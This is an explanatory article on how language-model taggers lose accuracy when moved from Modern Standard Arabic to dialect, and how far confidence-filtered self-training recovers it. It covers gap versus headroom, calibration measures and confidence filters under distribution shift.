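# Language models on shifted data: how accuracy is lost without labels, and how much confidence-filtered self-training recovers

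## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

In self-training, a model trains on its own predictions. Engineers use it when they have plenty of raw data but few or no correct answers (labels), which is common in language processing. For example, a company may have thousands of complaints about telephones that its staff have sorted by subject, and then need to sort complaints about bank accounts. A research group may have newspaper text in which annotators have marked every personal name, and want to find the names in chat messages. A model that does well on the first kind of text often does worse on the second, and labelling the second kind by hand is slow and expensive.

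Arabic is a clear case of this. Most labelled Arabic data is in Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used in newspapers and formal writing, while most daily communication in the Arab world is in dialect. In *Self-Training Pre-Trained Language Models*, Khalifa, Abdul-Mageed and Shaalan (2021) trained models on the standard variety and used them on dialect, which differs in vocabulary, word formation and syntax. The models did named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on). The study's design is simple enough for a newcomer to follow every step, though the study is old for the field and its models are small compared with those of 2026.

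### From a language model to a tagger

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. A tagger does this for every word in a sentence. People usually build both with supervised learning. They attach the correct category, called the label, to each training example, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can.

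The model has usually gone through pretraining, a long first phase of training on ordinary, unlabelled text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the kind of pretraining that matters most for taggers. The algorithm picks a share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, 15% in the case of BERT, and replaces most of them with a blank. The model has to predict the missing tokens from the words on both sides. The original text supplies the right answers, so the method can use as much text as the web provides. XLM-RoBERTa, the model in the Arabic study, was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens in 100 languages. Its larger version has about 550 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Jurafsky and Martin call relatively small for a language model.

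After pretraining, the model can turn each token into a long list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The words on both sides of the token matter. For example, "Jordan" at the start of a sentence may refer to a basketball player or a country, and only the words after it show which.

Fine-tuning is the second, much shorter phase. Engineers add a small layer on top of the pretrained network to convert each token's list of numbers into one score per label, then train the model on labelled examples of the task. Because the network has already learned a good deal about how words behave, it needs far fewer labelled examples than a model trained from scratch.

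The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a tagger with only three labels produces these scores for "Jordan":

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
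| Location | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Not a name | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The model's prediction is "person", and its confidence is 0.844, the highest of the three probabilities. The formula does not guarantee that this number is the chance of being right. It makes the probabilities add up to 1 over the labels on the list, even for a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Confidence also depends on the size of the scores. Doubling all three, to 6, 2 and 0, keeps the labels in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.980. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time, and this can only be checked by measurement.

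Fine-tuning uses the same probabilities to correct the model. For each token, it computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If "Jordan" is a person in this sentence, the loss is 0.17. If it is a location, the loss is 2.17, and the algorithm changes the parameters to raise the probability of "location". The calculation is the same whether or not the label marked as correct is right, so a wrong label trains the model to repeat the error. In self-training, no human checks these labels.

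### Source data, target data and the ways they can differ

A model's source data are the labelled data it was fine-tuned on. Its target data are the related but different data that people then use it on, for which they have no training labels. Guo and Yu (2022) call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation in their survey, *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models*. In the Arabic study, the source is labelled standard Arabic and the target is dialectal Arabic.

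Distribution shift is any difference between source and target data in the inputs, the label frequencies, or the relation between inputs and labels. Researchers distinguish the three because they cause different kinds of damage. A spam filter trained on a lawyer's mailbox can illustrate all of them.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule connecting them to labels stays the same. For example, a spam filter trained on a lawyer's mailbox might be moved to a nurse's. Her messages are about rotas and wards rather than contracts and hearings, but a message that counts as spam in one mailbox would also count as spam in the other. When the filter fails, it is because it wasn't trained on the nurse's vocabulary.

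Label shift means that the categories become more or less common while the messages within each category look as they did before. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. In a mailbox where 10% of messages are spam, a message with that phrase has about a 53% probability of being spam. In a mailbox where half the messages are spam, the probability rises to about 91%, even though the phrase is just as common within each category as before. A filter that still gives 53% in the second mailbox gives an estimate that is far too low.

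With concept shift, the same words have a different correct label. The lawyer signed up for a weekly wine newsletter and wants to receive it, but another user marks the same newsletter as spam. The filter has learned a rule that is wrong for its new user, and it may apply that rule with high confidence because the newsletter is well represented in the source data.

Real data usually involve several of these shifts at once. Dialectal Arabic brings new vocabulary and sentence structure, which are changes in the inputs. Social media posts may well contain fewer names of organisations than news reports do, which would change the label frequencies. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that the same written word can mean different things in different varieties of Arabic. This is concept shift if the input is the word alone, but it may not be if the input is the whole sentence, because the surrounding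 words can show that the sentence is in dialect. In that case, the problem is that the model never learned what the word means in that context.

The distinction matters for any method that works without target labels, because unlabelled text carries information only about inputs. A method can detect new vocabulary from this text, and can sometimes infer a shift in label frequencies if each category still looks the way it did. But if two users receive the same mail and disagree only about what is spam, their unlabelled mailboxes are identical, so no number of unlabelled messages will reveal the disagreement.

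### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Zero-shot transfer means applying a fine-tuned model directly to target data, with no labelled target examples in its training. The model has still seen thousands of labelled examples of the task, all from the source, and it may have seen the target variety in pretraining. Khalifa and colleagues chose XLM-RoBERTa partly because its web text was more likely to include dialect than the Arabic Wikipedia text used to train a rival model. They still use the term "zero-shot" after adding unlabelled dialect text for self-training, because it refers only to labels. Exposure in pretraining is a poor guide to accuracy on the target. *Zero-Resource Multi-Dialectal Arabic Natural Language Understanding* (2021) cautions that a large quantity of pretraining text can create a false impression that a model will handle language varieties it was not fine-tuned on.

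In work on chatbots and other large models, "zero-shot" usually refers to prompting. A user writes an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and pastes in the review, without giving any worked examples. The model is not fine-tuned on the user's task, so there is no source data in the sense defined above, and the model relies on its earlier training. Prompting is a real alternative for someone who has no labels, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook's chapter on text classification, list its tendency to produce false statements among the reasons supervised learning remained the most common choice. From here on, "zero-shot" has the transfer meaning unless otherwise noted.

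### Self-training

Confidence-filtered self-training starts with a model fine-tuned on the source data. The model predicts a label for each example in the unlabelled target data, and each prediction is recorded with its confidence. One of several possible selection rules is used to keep only the most confident predictions. The kept examples are added to the training data with their predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, in place of human-written ones. The model is then trained again on the enlarged set, and the process repeats with the new model until a stopping rule is met.

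Self-training looks circular, because a model seems to have little left to learn from a sentence it already labels correctly and with high confidence. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), states that a model that labelled all the new data at once and trained on the result would perform exactly like the model it started from. Any gain has to come from the other things a confidently labelled example contains.

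An early study of ambiguous words shows how that can happen. David Yarowsky's 1995 paper *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* set out to separate two senses of "plant", the living thing and the factory, in 7,538 unlabelled passages. It first labelled passages containing "life" as the living sense and passages containing "manufacturing" as the factory sense, which left 7,350 passages unlabelled. A simple classifier trained on the 188 labelled passages then learned further clues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" and "employee" for the factory. It could use these to label passages that contained neither of the original clue words. Passages labelled with a probability above a threshold were added to the training set, and the classifier was trained again to find more clues.

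Self-training may help with dialect through the same mechanism. A post in Egyptian Arabic may mention a city whose name is spelled as it is in newspapers, surrounded by words that never occur in the source data. The model labels the city with confidence, the post enters the training set, and the unfamiliar words around the name become clues for the next round. This mechanism spreads mistakes just as easily. Yarowsky warned that a strong but misleading clue could become entrenched in the wrong group. He removed examples from the training set when their probability fell below the threshold, and he varied the threshold at random to dislodge such errors.

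The idea is older than his paper. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a signal detector that learned from "its own output instead of a teacher". Yarowsky credited Marti Hearst with a 1991 version that added the most confidently tagged sentences to a hand-labelled set, much like the procedure above. The term "pseudo-label" became associated with neural networks through *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), which trained a network on images of handwritten digits, only a few of them labelled. Lee used no confidence filter. He gave every unlabelled image the class with the highest predicted probability and recomputed these labels each time the network's parameters changed. To limit the harm from poor early predictions, he gave the pseudo-labels zero weight at the start of training and raised the weight gradually.

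In both of these experiments the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same collection, and Amini and colleagues include that condition in their formal definition of the problem. The condition no longer holds when the unlabelled data comes from a new dialect or a new group of users. The model's confidence was shaped by training on source data, but the procedure now uses it to pick out correct labels in different data, where the model makes more mistakes and there are no true labels to check them against. Can training on its own confident predictions still teach the model what the missing labels would have taught it?

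## Measuring how much accuracy is lost on the new data

Researchers need labels to measure how much a model loses by training without them. They therefore use target data that people have already labelled, keep the labels out of training, and then score the model against them. This lets them measure two quantities that are easy to confuse.

The source-target gap is the model's score on source test data minus its score on target test data. Headroom is the score of a model trained with target labels minus the score of the unadapted model, both on the same target test data. Self-training tries to make up for missing target labels, so headroom is the better guide to how much it might gain.

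*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between the gap and the headroom with an invented example. A model trained on collection A scores 90 on A and 75 on two other collections, B and C, so the gap is 15 points in both cases. B is harder than A, and a model trained on B's own labels scores only 80 on B, so the headroom there is 5. A model trained on C's labels scores 70 on C, worse than the model from A, so the headroom is −5. There can also be headroom when the score rises. If the model trained on C scores 85 on A, that is 15 points higher than its score on C, but the model trained on A scores 90 there, so the headroom is 5.

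A simple equation connects the two measures:

gap = headroom + difference in difficulty

The last term, the difference in difficulty, is the score of a source-trained model on source data minus the score of a target-trained model on target data. Calderon and colleagues measured all three quantities across seven tasks and more than 14,000 combinations of model, source and target. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for 27% to 96% of the variation in the gap, depending on the task, but only 2% to 60% of the variation in headroom. A large gap often meant only that the target was harder. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the losses are out of date, but the equation holds for any model.

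### Names in Arabic tweets

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa to find names, training it on ANERCorp, which contains about 150,000 tokens of labelled news text in standard Arabic. No purely dialectal collection labelled for names was publicly available, so they made one from an existing set of labelled tweets that mixed dialect with standard Arabic. To separate the two, they trained a classifier on comments from Arabic news sites, and it was right on 89.4% of the test comments. They kept the tweets that it assigned to one variety with a probability above 0.90. This gave them 2,027 standard tweets and 1,695 dialect tweets, and they used 70% of each for testing.

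Tweets that mix the two varieties probably get an intermediate probability, in which case this filter removes them. The two test sets then differ more than two random samples would, and the measured difference in accuracy is probably larger than a user with ordinary mixed text would see.

Khalifa and colleagues report F1 for this task, calculated for each type of name and then averaged. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Precision is the share of the names the model marks that are right, and recall is the share of the true names that it finds. Plain accuracy would be of little use because so few words are names. In their dialect development set, a tagger that marked every word as "not a name" would be right about 95% of the time, about as often as the base model.

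The base model scored 60.42 on the standard tweets and 40.07 on the dialect tweets, a difference of 20.35 points. The large model, with twice as many parameters, scored 68.32 and 47.35, a difference of 20.97. The extra size raised both scores by more than 7 points but did nothing to close the distance between them. (Another table in the paper gives the base model 61.88 on standard tweets, which would make its difference 21.81.)

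The source data is newspaper text, so neither set of tweets is strictly source data. The base model scored 87.75 on ANERCorp's own test set, 47.68 points higher than on dialect tweets. Of those points, 27.33 are lost between newspapers and standard tweets, a change that doesn't involve dialect. The 20-point gap between standard and dialect tweets is a better estimate of the effect of dialect, because both test sets consist of tweets.

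Khalifa and colleagues did not train a model on dialect tweets alone, so we don't know how much name recognition on those tweets could improve. When they trained the base model on the labelled tweets, it scored 60.39 on standard and dialect tweets together, almost the same as the unadapted model's 60.42 on standard tweets. The test sets differ, so the two scores cannot be subtracted, but they are a rough sign that tweets are hard even for a model trained on labelled ones.

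### Parts of speech in three dialects

Khalifa and colleagues reported both measures for part-of-speech tagging. They used the dataset from *Multi-Dialect Arabic POS Tagging* (Darwish, Mubarak and colleagues, 2018), which has 350 tweets for each dialect. They fine-tuned the base model on the standard Arabic part, where it scored 96.30%, and tested it on the dialects. They also reported the same model's accuracy after fine-tuning with dialect labels.

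| Dialect | Without dialect labels | With dialect labels | Gap | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 78.38 | 94.70 | 17.92 | 16.32 |
| Gulf | 83.72 | 92.18 | 12.58 | 8.46 |
| Levantine | 78.17 | 89.98 | 18.13 | 11.81 |

The gaps for Egyptian and Levantine are almost equal, but Egyptian has 4.5 points more headroom. Levantine appears to be harder to tag than Egyptian, at least with this much training data, and 6.32 points of its gap remain even with labels. The choice of measure also changes how good a method looks, since a 3-point gain on Levantine would recover 17% of the gap but 25% of the headroom.

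Khalifa and colleagues describe the training behind the scores with dialect labels as standard fine-tuning on the dataset's original splits, but they do not state whether they trained one model per dialect or one model on all the varieties together. The choice probably matters little, since the dialect scores changed by less than a point when Darwish and colleagues tried both with an older kind of tagger. The amount of labelled data matters more. Each dialect has only about 245 training tweets, and more would probably raise both the scores and the headroom.

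The gap reflects genre as well as dialect. Khalifa and colleagues describe all the data as tweets, but Darwish and colleagues took their standard Arabic sample from news text. The news sample has more nouns and adjectives and fewer verbs and pronouns than the tweets, a label shift that Darwish and colleagues attribute to genre. The tweets also need tags for hashtags, user names, web addresses and emoticons, which a tagger can hardly learn from news.

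Darwish and colleagues' own tagger, which had no pretraining, scored 52.0% on Levantine when trained on the news sentences, 74.7% when trained on Egyptian tweets, and 87.9% when trained on Levantine tweets. The news-trained version was 41.6 points less accurate on Levantine than on standard Arabic, a gap more than twice that of XLM-RoBERTa. The two experiments differ in details such as how they split words, but pretraining on web text probably accounts for much of XLM-RoBERTa's smaller gap.

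### What the unadapted model gets wrong

Khalifa and colleagues looked at the base model's errors on the dialect tweets they had kept for development. It marked 159 tokens as names that were not names, and missed 162 tokens that were. Of the 159 false names, it labelled 130 as people. It did best on real people, with 117 of 187 tokens correct, and worst on organisations, with 5 correct. (The paper's two counts of organisation tokens in these tweets disagree, at 72 and 88.)

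They then read through false names by hand and found several causes. Some dialect words look like standard words that signal a name. The model labelled one dialect word for "we want" as a person because it is spelled like the standard word for "prophet", which usually comes before a person's name. It labelled the Egyptian word for "who" as a place because that word looks like the standard word for "to". Other errors came from the way people write online. For example, the model labelled an interjection like "LOL", stretched out with repeated letters, as a person.

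Words that do not exist in standard Arabic caused a third group of errors. The model labelled dialect words for "now" and "what" as names of people, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it defaults to the most common name label in its training data for unfamiliar words. Idioms built from words that usually belong to names also caused errors. For example, the word for "capable" appears in a dialect expression meaning "magically".

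These examples are all errors that self-training later corrected, so they may not be typical of the unadapted model's errors. The errors that remained include organisations missing from ANERCorp, such as the Muslim Brotherhood and the Al Arabiya television channel. A tagger may also miss an organisation's name in a standard Arabic newspaper if the name was not in its training data, so dialect is not the only reason for these errors.

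### Whether newer models still lose accuracy

A newer test of fine-tuned taggers supports that point. For *Konooz*, Jarrar, Hamad and Khalilia (2025) collected and labelled new text in standard Arabic and 15 dialects. A tagger trained on ANERCorp scored 84% on ANERCorp's test data and 58% on the new standard text. Its scores on the dialects ranged from 36% for Algerian to 66% for Egyptian and averaged about 49%. (The paper prints an average of 59% over all 16 varieties, but the individual scores average about 50%.) About three quarters of the average loss on the dialects therefore appears on new text in standard Arabic, the variety the tagger was trained on. In the earlier study, moving from newspapers to standard tweets accounted for a little over half of the loss.

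The tagger did better on Egyptian than on standard Arabic, probably because ANERCorp contains a lot of news about Egypt. Some of the loss may also come from the labels, which Jarrar and colleagues had to convert to match ANERCorp's categories.

People usually prompt today's largest models, so there is no source data to measure a gap from. The nearest equivalent is the difference between their scores on standard and dialect text. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference using questions with the same content in standard and dialect Arabic. The table shows accuracy for Gemma-4-31B, the best model in the paper's overall ranking, and Jais-2-8B, a smaller model built for Arabic.

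| Task | Model | Standard | Dialect | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Gemma | 94.4 | 89.6 | 4.9 (3.7 to 6.1) |
| | Jais | 82.1 | 73.2 | 8.9 (7.0 to 10.9) |
| Topic of a text | Gemma | 88.8 | 88.1 | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.6) |
| | Jais | 81.2 | 80.0 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.2) |
| Knowledge questions | Gemma | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.4 (2.6 to 4.2) |
| | Jais | 53.2 | 49.4 | 3.8 (2.8 to 4.9) |
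| Banking requests (Palestinian) | Gemma | 75.9 | 71.5 | 4.4 (3.3 to 5.5) |
| | Jais | 20.4 | 16.6 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.7) |

A small difference between accuracy on standard Arabic and on dialect is not enough to recommend a model. In the banking results, Jais loses slightly less accuracy than Gemma, but only because it also gets most of the standard questions wrong. The difference can also shrink without any improvement on dialect. Elsafty and colleagues tested two versions of Jev, a system that chooses from a fixed list of answers. On the knowledge questions, the difference fell from 4.6 points in the older version to 3.6 in the newer one because accuracy on standard Arabic dropped by almost a point, while accuracy on dialect stayed at 81.1%.

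Calderon and colleagues' older results contain a more extreme case. On a task of finding opinions about particular features of a product, their best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 on new subject areas, while GPT-4, prompted with four examples, fell only from 51.0 to 47.9. The two models were almost equally good on the new subjects, even though GPT-4's smaller drop makes it look far more robust.

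Other recent tests still show a loss, but its size varies. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DialectalArabicMMLU*, the source of the knowledge questions above, found lower accuracy in every dialect than in standard Arabic. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) describes the difference for most models as "not drastic". *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports small losses on less prestigious dialect forms, with the caution that even the best scores were only around 66%, and questions a model cannot answer in any variety cannot reveal a loss when the dialect changes.

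Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, report the largest recent loss. They tested 27 systems, including GPT-6 Astra three days after its release, and each scored 14 to 18 points lower on Iraqi Arabic than on standard Arabic. They wrote new Iraqi questions instead of translating the standard ones, because they argue that translated questions measure the translator's language instead of the speaker's. Some of the new questions concern Iraqi history and institutions, so the difference may partly reflect harder questions. If they are right about translation, the matched tests may understate the loss on text that people actually write.

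Large models therefore still lose accuracy in 2026, but the loss on matched questions is mostly below 10 points. Khalifa and colleagues found larger differences, of 12 to 21 points, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. None of these tests measures how well large models tag names or parts of speech in dialect.

A large gap can arise even when source and target are almost identical. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced one. They first trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly if the question had the heading "Distribution: A" and refused if it had the heading "Distribution: B", while "Bob" did the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions with the A heading. Its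 accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions with the B heading it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. They present this as proof that such a failure is possible and caution that it may not resemble failures that arise naturally. The experiment also doesn't measure how common natural failures are.

### Checking with a small labelled sample

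Published results vary too much by task, dialect and model to predict the loss on someone else's data. A team can estimate its own by labelling a small random sample of the target data and counting how often the model is right. If the model is right on a share p of n independent examples, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 78%, close to the unadapted model's scores on Egyptian and Levantine, a sample of 200 examples gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That is enough to show that the model has fallen well below its 96% on standard Arabic. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 730 examples, and reducing it to 2 takes about 1,650.

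The formula fails when a model gets everything right, giving a margin of zero for 40 correct answers out of 40. Alseelawi and Aljumaily instead use the Wilson interval, which puts the true accuracy in that case between about 91% and 100%. When 78% of 200 answers are correct, the two methods give nearly the same range.

The examples also have to be independent. A team learns less from 200 words in ten tweets than from 200 words in 200 tweets, because one unusual writer can cause many errors. Elsafty and colleagues had the same problem with their reading test, where 4,500 comparisons came from 488 articles. They calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole articles at random, so questions about the same article stayed together. Measuring accuracy on names takes an even larger sample. Only about 5% of the tokens in the Arabic study's dialect tweets belong to names, so 200 random tokens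 would include about 11 name tokens.

A sample of 200 is too small to judge most improvements. In the Arabic study, self-training raised part-of-speech accuracy by at most about 2.5 points, or five words in 200. Testing the old and new models on the same words makes the comparison more precise, because words on which they agree no longer add noise, but a difference of five words could still easily be due to chance.

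A test sample also cannot measure headroom by itself, because that requires a model trained with target labels. In the Arabic study, though, about 245 labelled tweets per dialect were enough to gain 8 to 16 points. A team that can fully label a few hundred tweets for training, and a separate set for testing, should also try training on the first set directly.

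## Testing whether confidence still tracks correctness

A tagger's accuracy on a labelled sample, such as 78% of dialect words, doesn't identify which predictions to trust on the rest of the data, so self-training relies on the model's confidence. Calibration and ranking are separate measures of how good that confidence is. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate at which the model is right, and ranking is how strongly correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A team that keeps every prediction above a set confidence needs calibration to know how many errors to expect, while a team that keeps a fixed number of the most confident predictions needs only ranking.

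### Measuring calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group labelled predictions into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are right:

ECE = sum over all bins b of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number. An example with 100 predictions and three bins:

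| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.13, or 13 percentage points, the unit used for all ECE figures below. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that binning only approximates calibration error, because no finite sample contains enough predictions at each exact confidence. Two other limitations matter for self-training. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, and it includes predictions that a confidence filter would discard. In the example, the filter would probably keep the top bin, where the calibration error is 16 points.

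AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

A model's confidence can perfectly separate correct predictions from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that also applies to correct and wrong predictions. Suppose two correct predictions have confidences of 0.90 and 0.95, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.85. Both correct predictions rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.875, while only half the predictions are right.

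A model can also be well calibrated but unable to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8, it has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, found a case close to this. They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to state its confidence before starting a maths problem. Its ECE was 2.3 points, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for picking out correct answers. When the data changed from maths to trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 83% to 62% and its ECE rose to 18.3 points.

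### What a confidence filter lets through

Suppose a model labels 1,000 target inputs and gets 700 right. A filter keeps predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 60% of the correct predictions and 30% of the wrong ones pass. The filter therefore keeps 420 correct predictions and 90 wrong ones, so 82% of the 510 kept predictions are right. If confidence were calibrated, at least 90% would be right, so a team that trusted the confidence scores would expect no more than about 51 errors. The kept set is still 12 points more accurate than the full set, but the filter also discards 280 correct predictions.

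The accuracy of the kept set depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks its predictions. In the Arabic study, the part-of-speech tagger was right about 96% of the time on standard Arabic. At the same pass rates, the filter would keep 576 correct and 12 wrong predictions out of 1,000, so 98% of the kept set would be right. Confidence separates right from wrong equally well in both cases, but the target data has many more wrong predictions. A threshold that looks safe on source data can therefore fail on target data even if shift leaves the ranking intact. If shift also damages the ranking, so that 45% of the wrong predictions pass instead of 30%, the accuracy of the kept set on target data falls from 82% to 76%.

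A team can check this directly by labeling some target inputs. In a random sample of 200, about 102 would pass this filter, so the kept set's accuracy would have a margin of error of 7 to 8 points. If the team draws all 200 from the predictions that pass, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, but the sample then includes no rejected predictions, so the team cannot use it to calculate an AUROC.

### Why shift makes confidence misleading

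A network can be overconfident even on data from the same source as its training set. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels almost all of its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident. In one of their image experiments, the error rate on test data fell from 29% to 27% during a stage of training that made the predicted probabilities worse.

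*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. Both accuracy and calibration got worse with shift, according to the summary of its results in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

Softmax divides probability only among the model's labels, so it can give one label a high probability even when none is correct. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 categories in a collection of newsgroup posts, then tested it on posts from the other five. None of its labels was correct for these posts, but it made many of its predictions with high confidence.

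The scores that go into softmax, called logits, can also grow on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The differences between the logits then usually keep growing, so the highest softmax probability approaches 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose probability exceeds the others far from the training data.

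In the proof, confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this cannot happen with real inputs such as images, because their range is bounded. The proof also does not apply directly to XLM-RoBERTa, the model in the Arabic study, because it uses a different kind of unit from the networks in the proof and rescales its internal values at every layer.

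In one experiment, a similar model was still very confident on unfamiliar text. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) trained RoBERTa to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They then gave it Wikipedia text, for which the task makes no sense. After three passes through the training data, its average confidence on this text was nearly 100%, higher than on the Quora questions.

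Another cause is that clues change their meaning. For example, the Arabic tagger labelled the dialect word for "we want", which is spelled like "prophet", as a person. If the clue was strong in the source data, the tagger can make such an error with high confidence. The error then ranks above many correct predictions, which damages the ranking as well as the calibration.

A change in label frequencies can also make confidence inaccurate. A spam filter moved to a mailbox with a larger share of spam would be underconfident about spam, and one moved to a mailbox with a smaller share would be overconfident.

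Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, tested pseudo-labels on VisDA-2017, an image dataset, with and without covariate shift. Without shift, the mix of predicted classes almost matched the true mix. With shift, the model almost never predicted four of the classes. Confidence also became worse at separating correct pseudo-labels from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.89 to 0.78. In pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the wrong one ranked higher 22% of the time, up from 11%. Ranking by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, got worse by a similar amount.

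That drop was measured on one kind of image network, and its size may not apply to text. It is still important evidence because a filter's ability to pick out correct pseudo-labels depends on how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, and most studies of confidence under shift report calibration error instead.

### The disagreement over fine-tuned encoders

Models pretrained to fill in blanks, such as BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, are called encoders. Three studies of their confidence appear to disagree.

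Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, gave the most favourable account. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with two older networks that had far fewer parameters and much less pretraining. The models did three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on another with the same kind of labels. The table shows their results for BERT, RoBERTa and ESIM, the stronger of the older networks.

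| Task | Model | Accuracy, source (%) | Accuracy, target (%) | ECE, source | ECE, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| Continuation | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
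| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

The encoders were better calibrated than ESIM on two of the three targets and slightly worse on the third, paraphrases from Twitter. Every model's calibration error was higher on target data than on source data, so the encoders' advantage over older models does not mean they were well calibrated.

The last row shows that RoBERTa's confidence did fall on the target data. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's average confidence on the continuation task was at least 80.7% on source data and at most 53.6% on target data. That is a drop of at least 27 points, while accuracy dropped by 41.

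Kong and colleagues found BERT much less well calibrated than Desai and Durrett had, although both tested it on data from the same source as the training data. Its ECE ranged from 6.7 to 11.6 points over six text classification datasets, whereas Desai and Durrett had found values below 3 points. On the 15 newsgroup categories, BERT was more accurate than an older convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher ECE (9.5 points against 4.0).

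Several differences between the studies could explain this. Kong and colleagues trained on about 7,000 to 22,500 examples, for up to ten passes over the data, and their tasks had 8 to 134 categories. Desai and Durrett's inference dataset is far larger, and their tasks had only two to four possible answers. Guo and colleagues described how a large network can fit a small training set completely and then keep becoming more confident. This explanation is plausible, but neither Kong and colleagues nor Desai and Durrett varied these factors one at a time to test it.

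The two studies also use different kinds of data from outside the training distribution. Kong and colleagues mostly use text from categories the model has never seen, so ideally the model would have low confidence in all its predictions. Desai and Durrett use new text with familiar labels, where some predictions are right and the model should be more confident in those than in the rest. Self-training on dialect is much closer to Desai and Durrett's setting.

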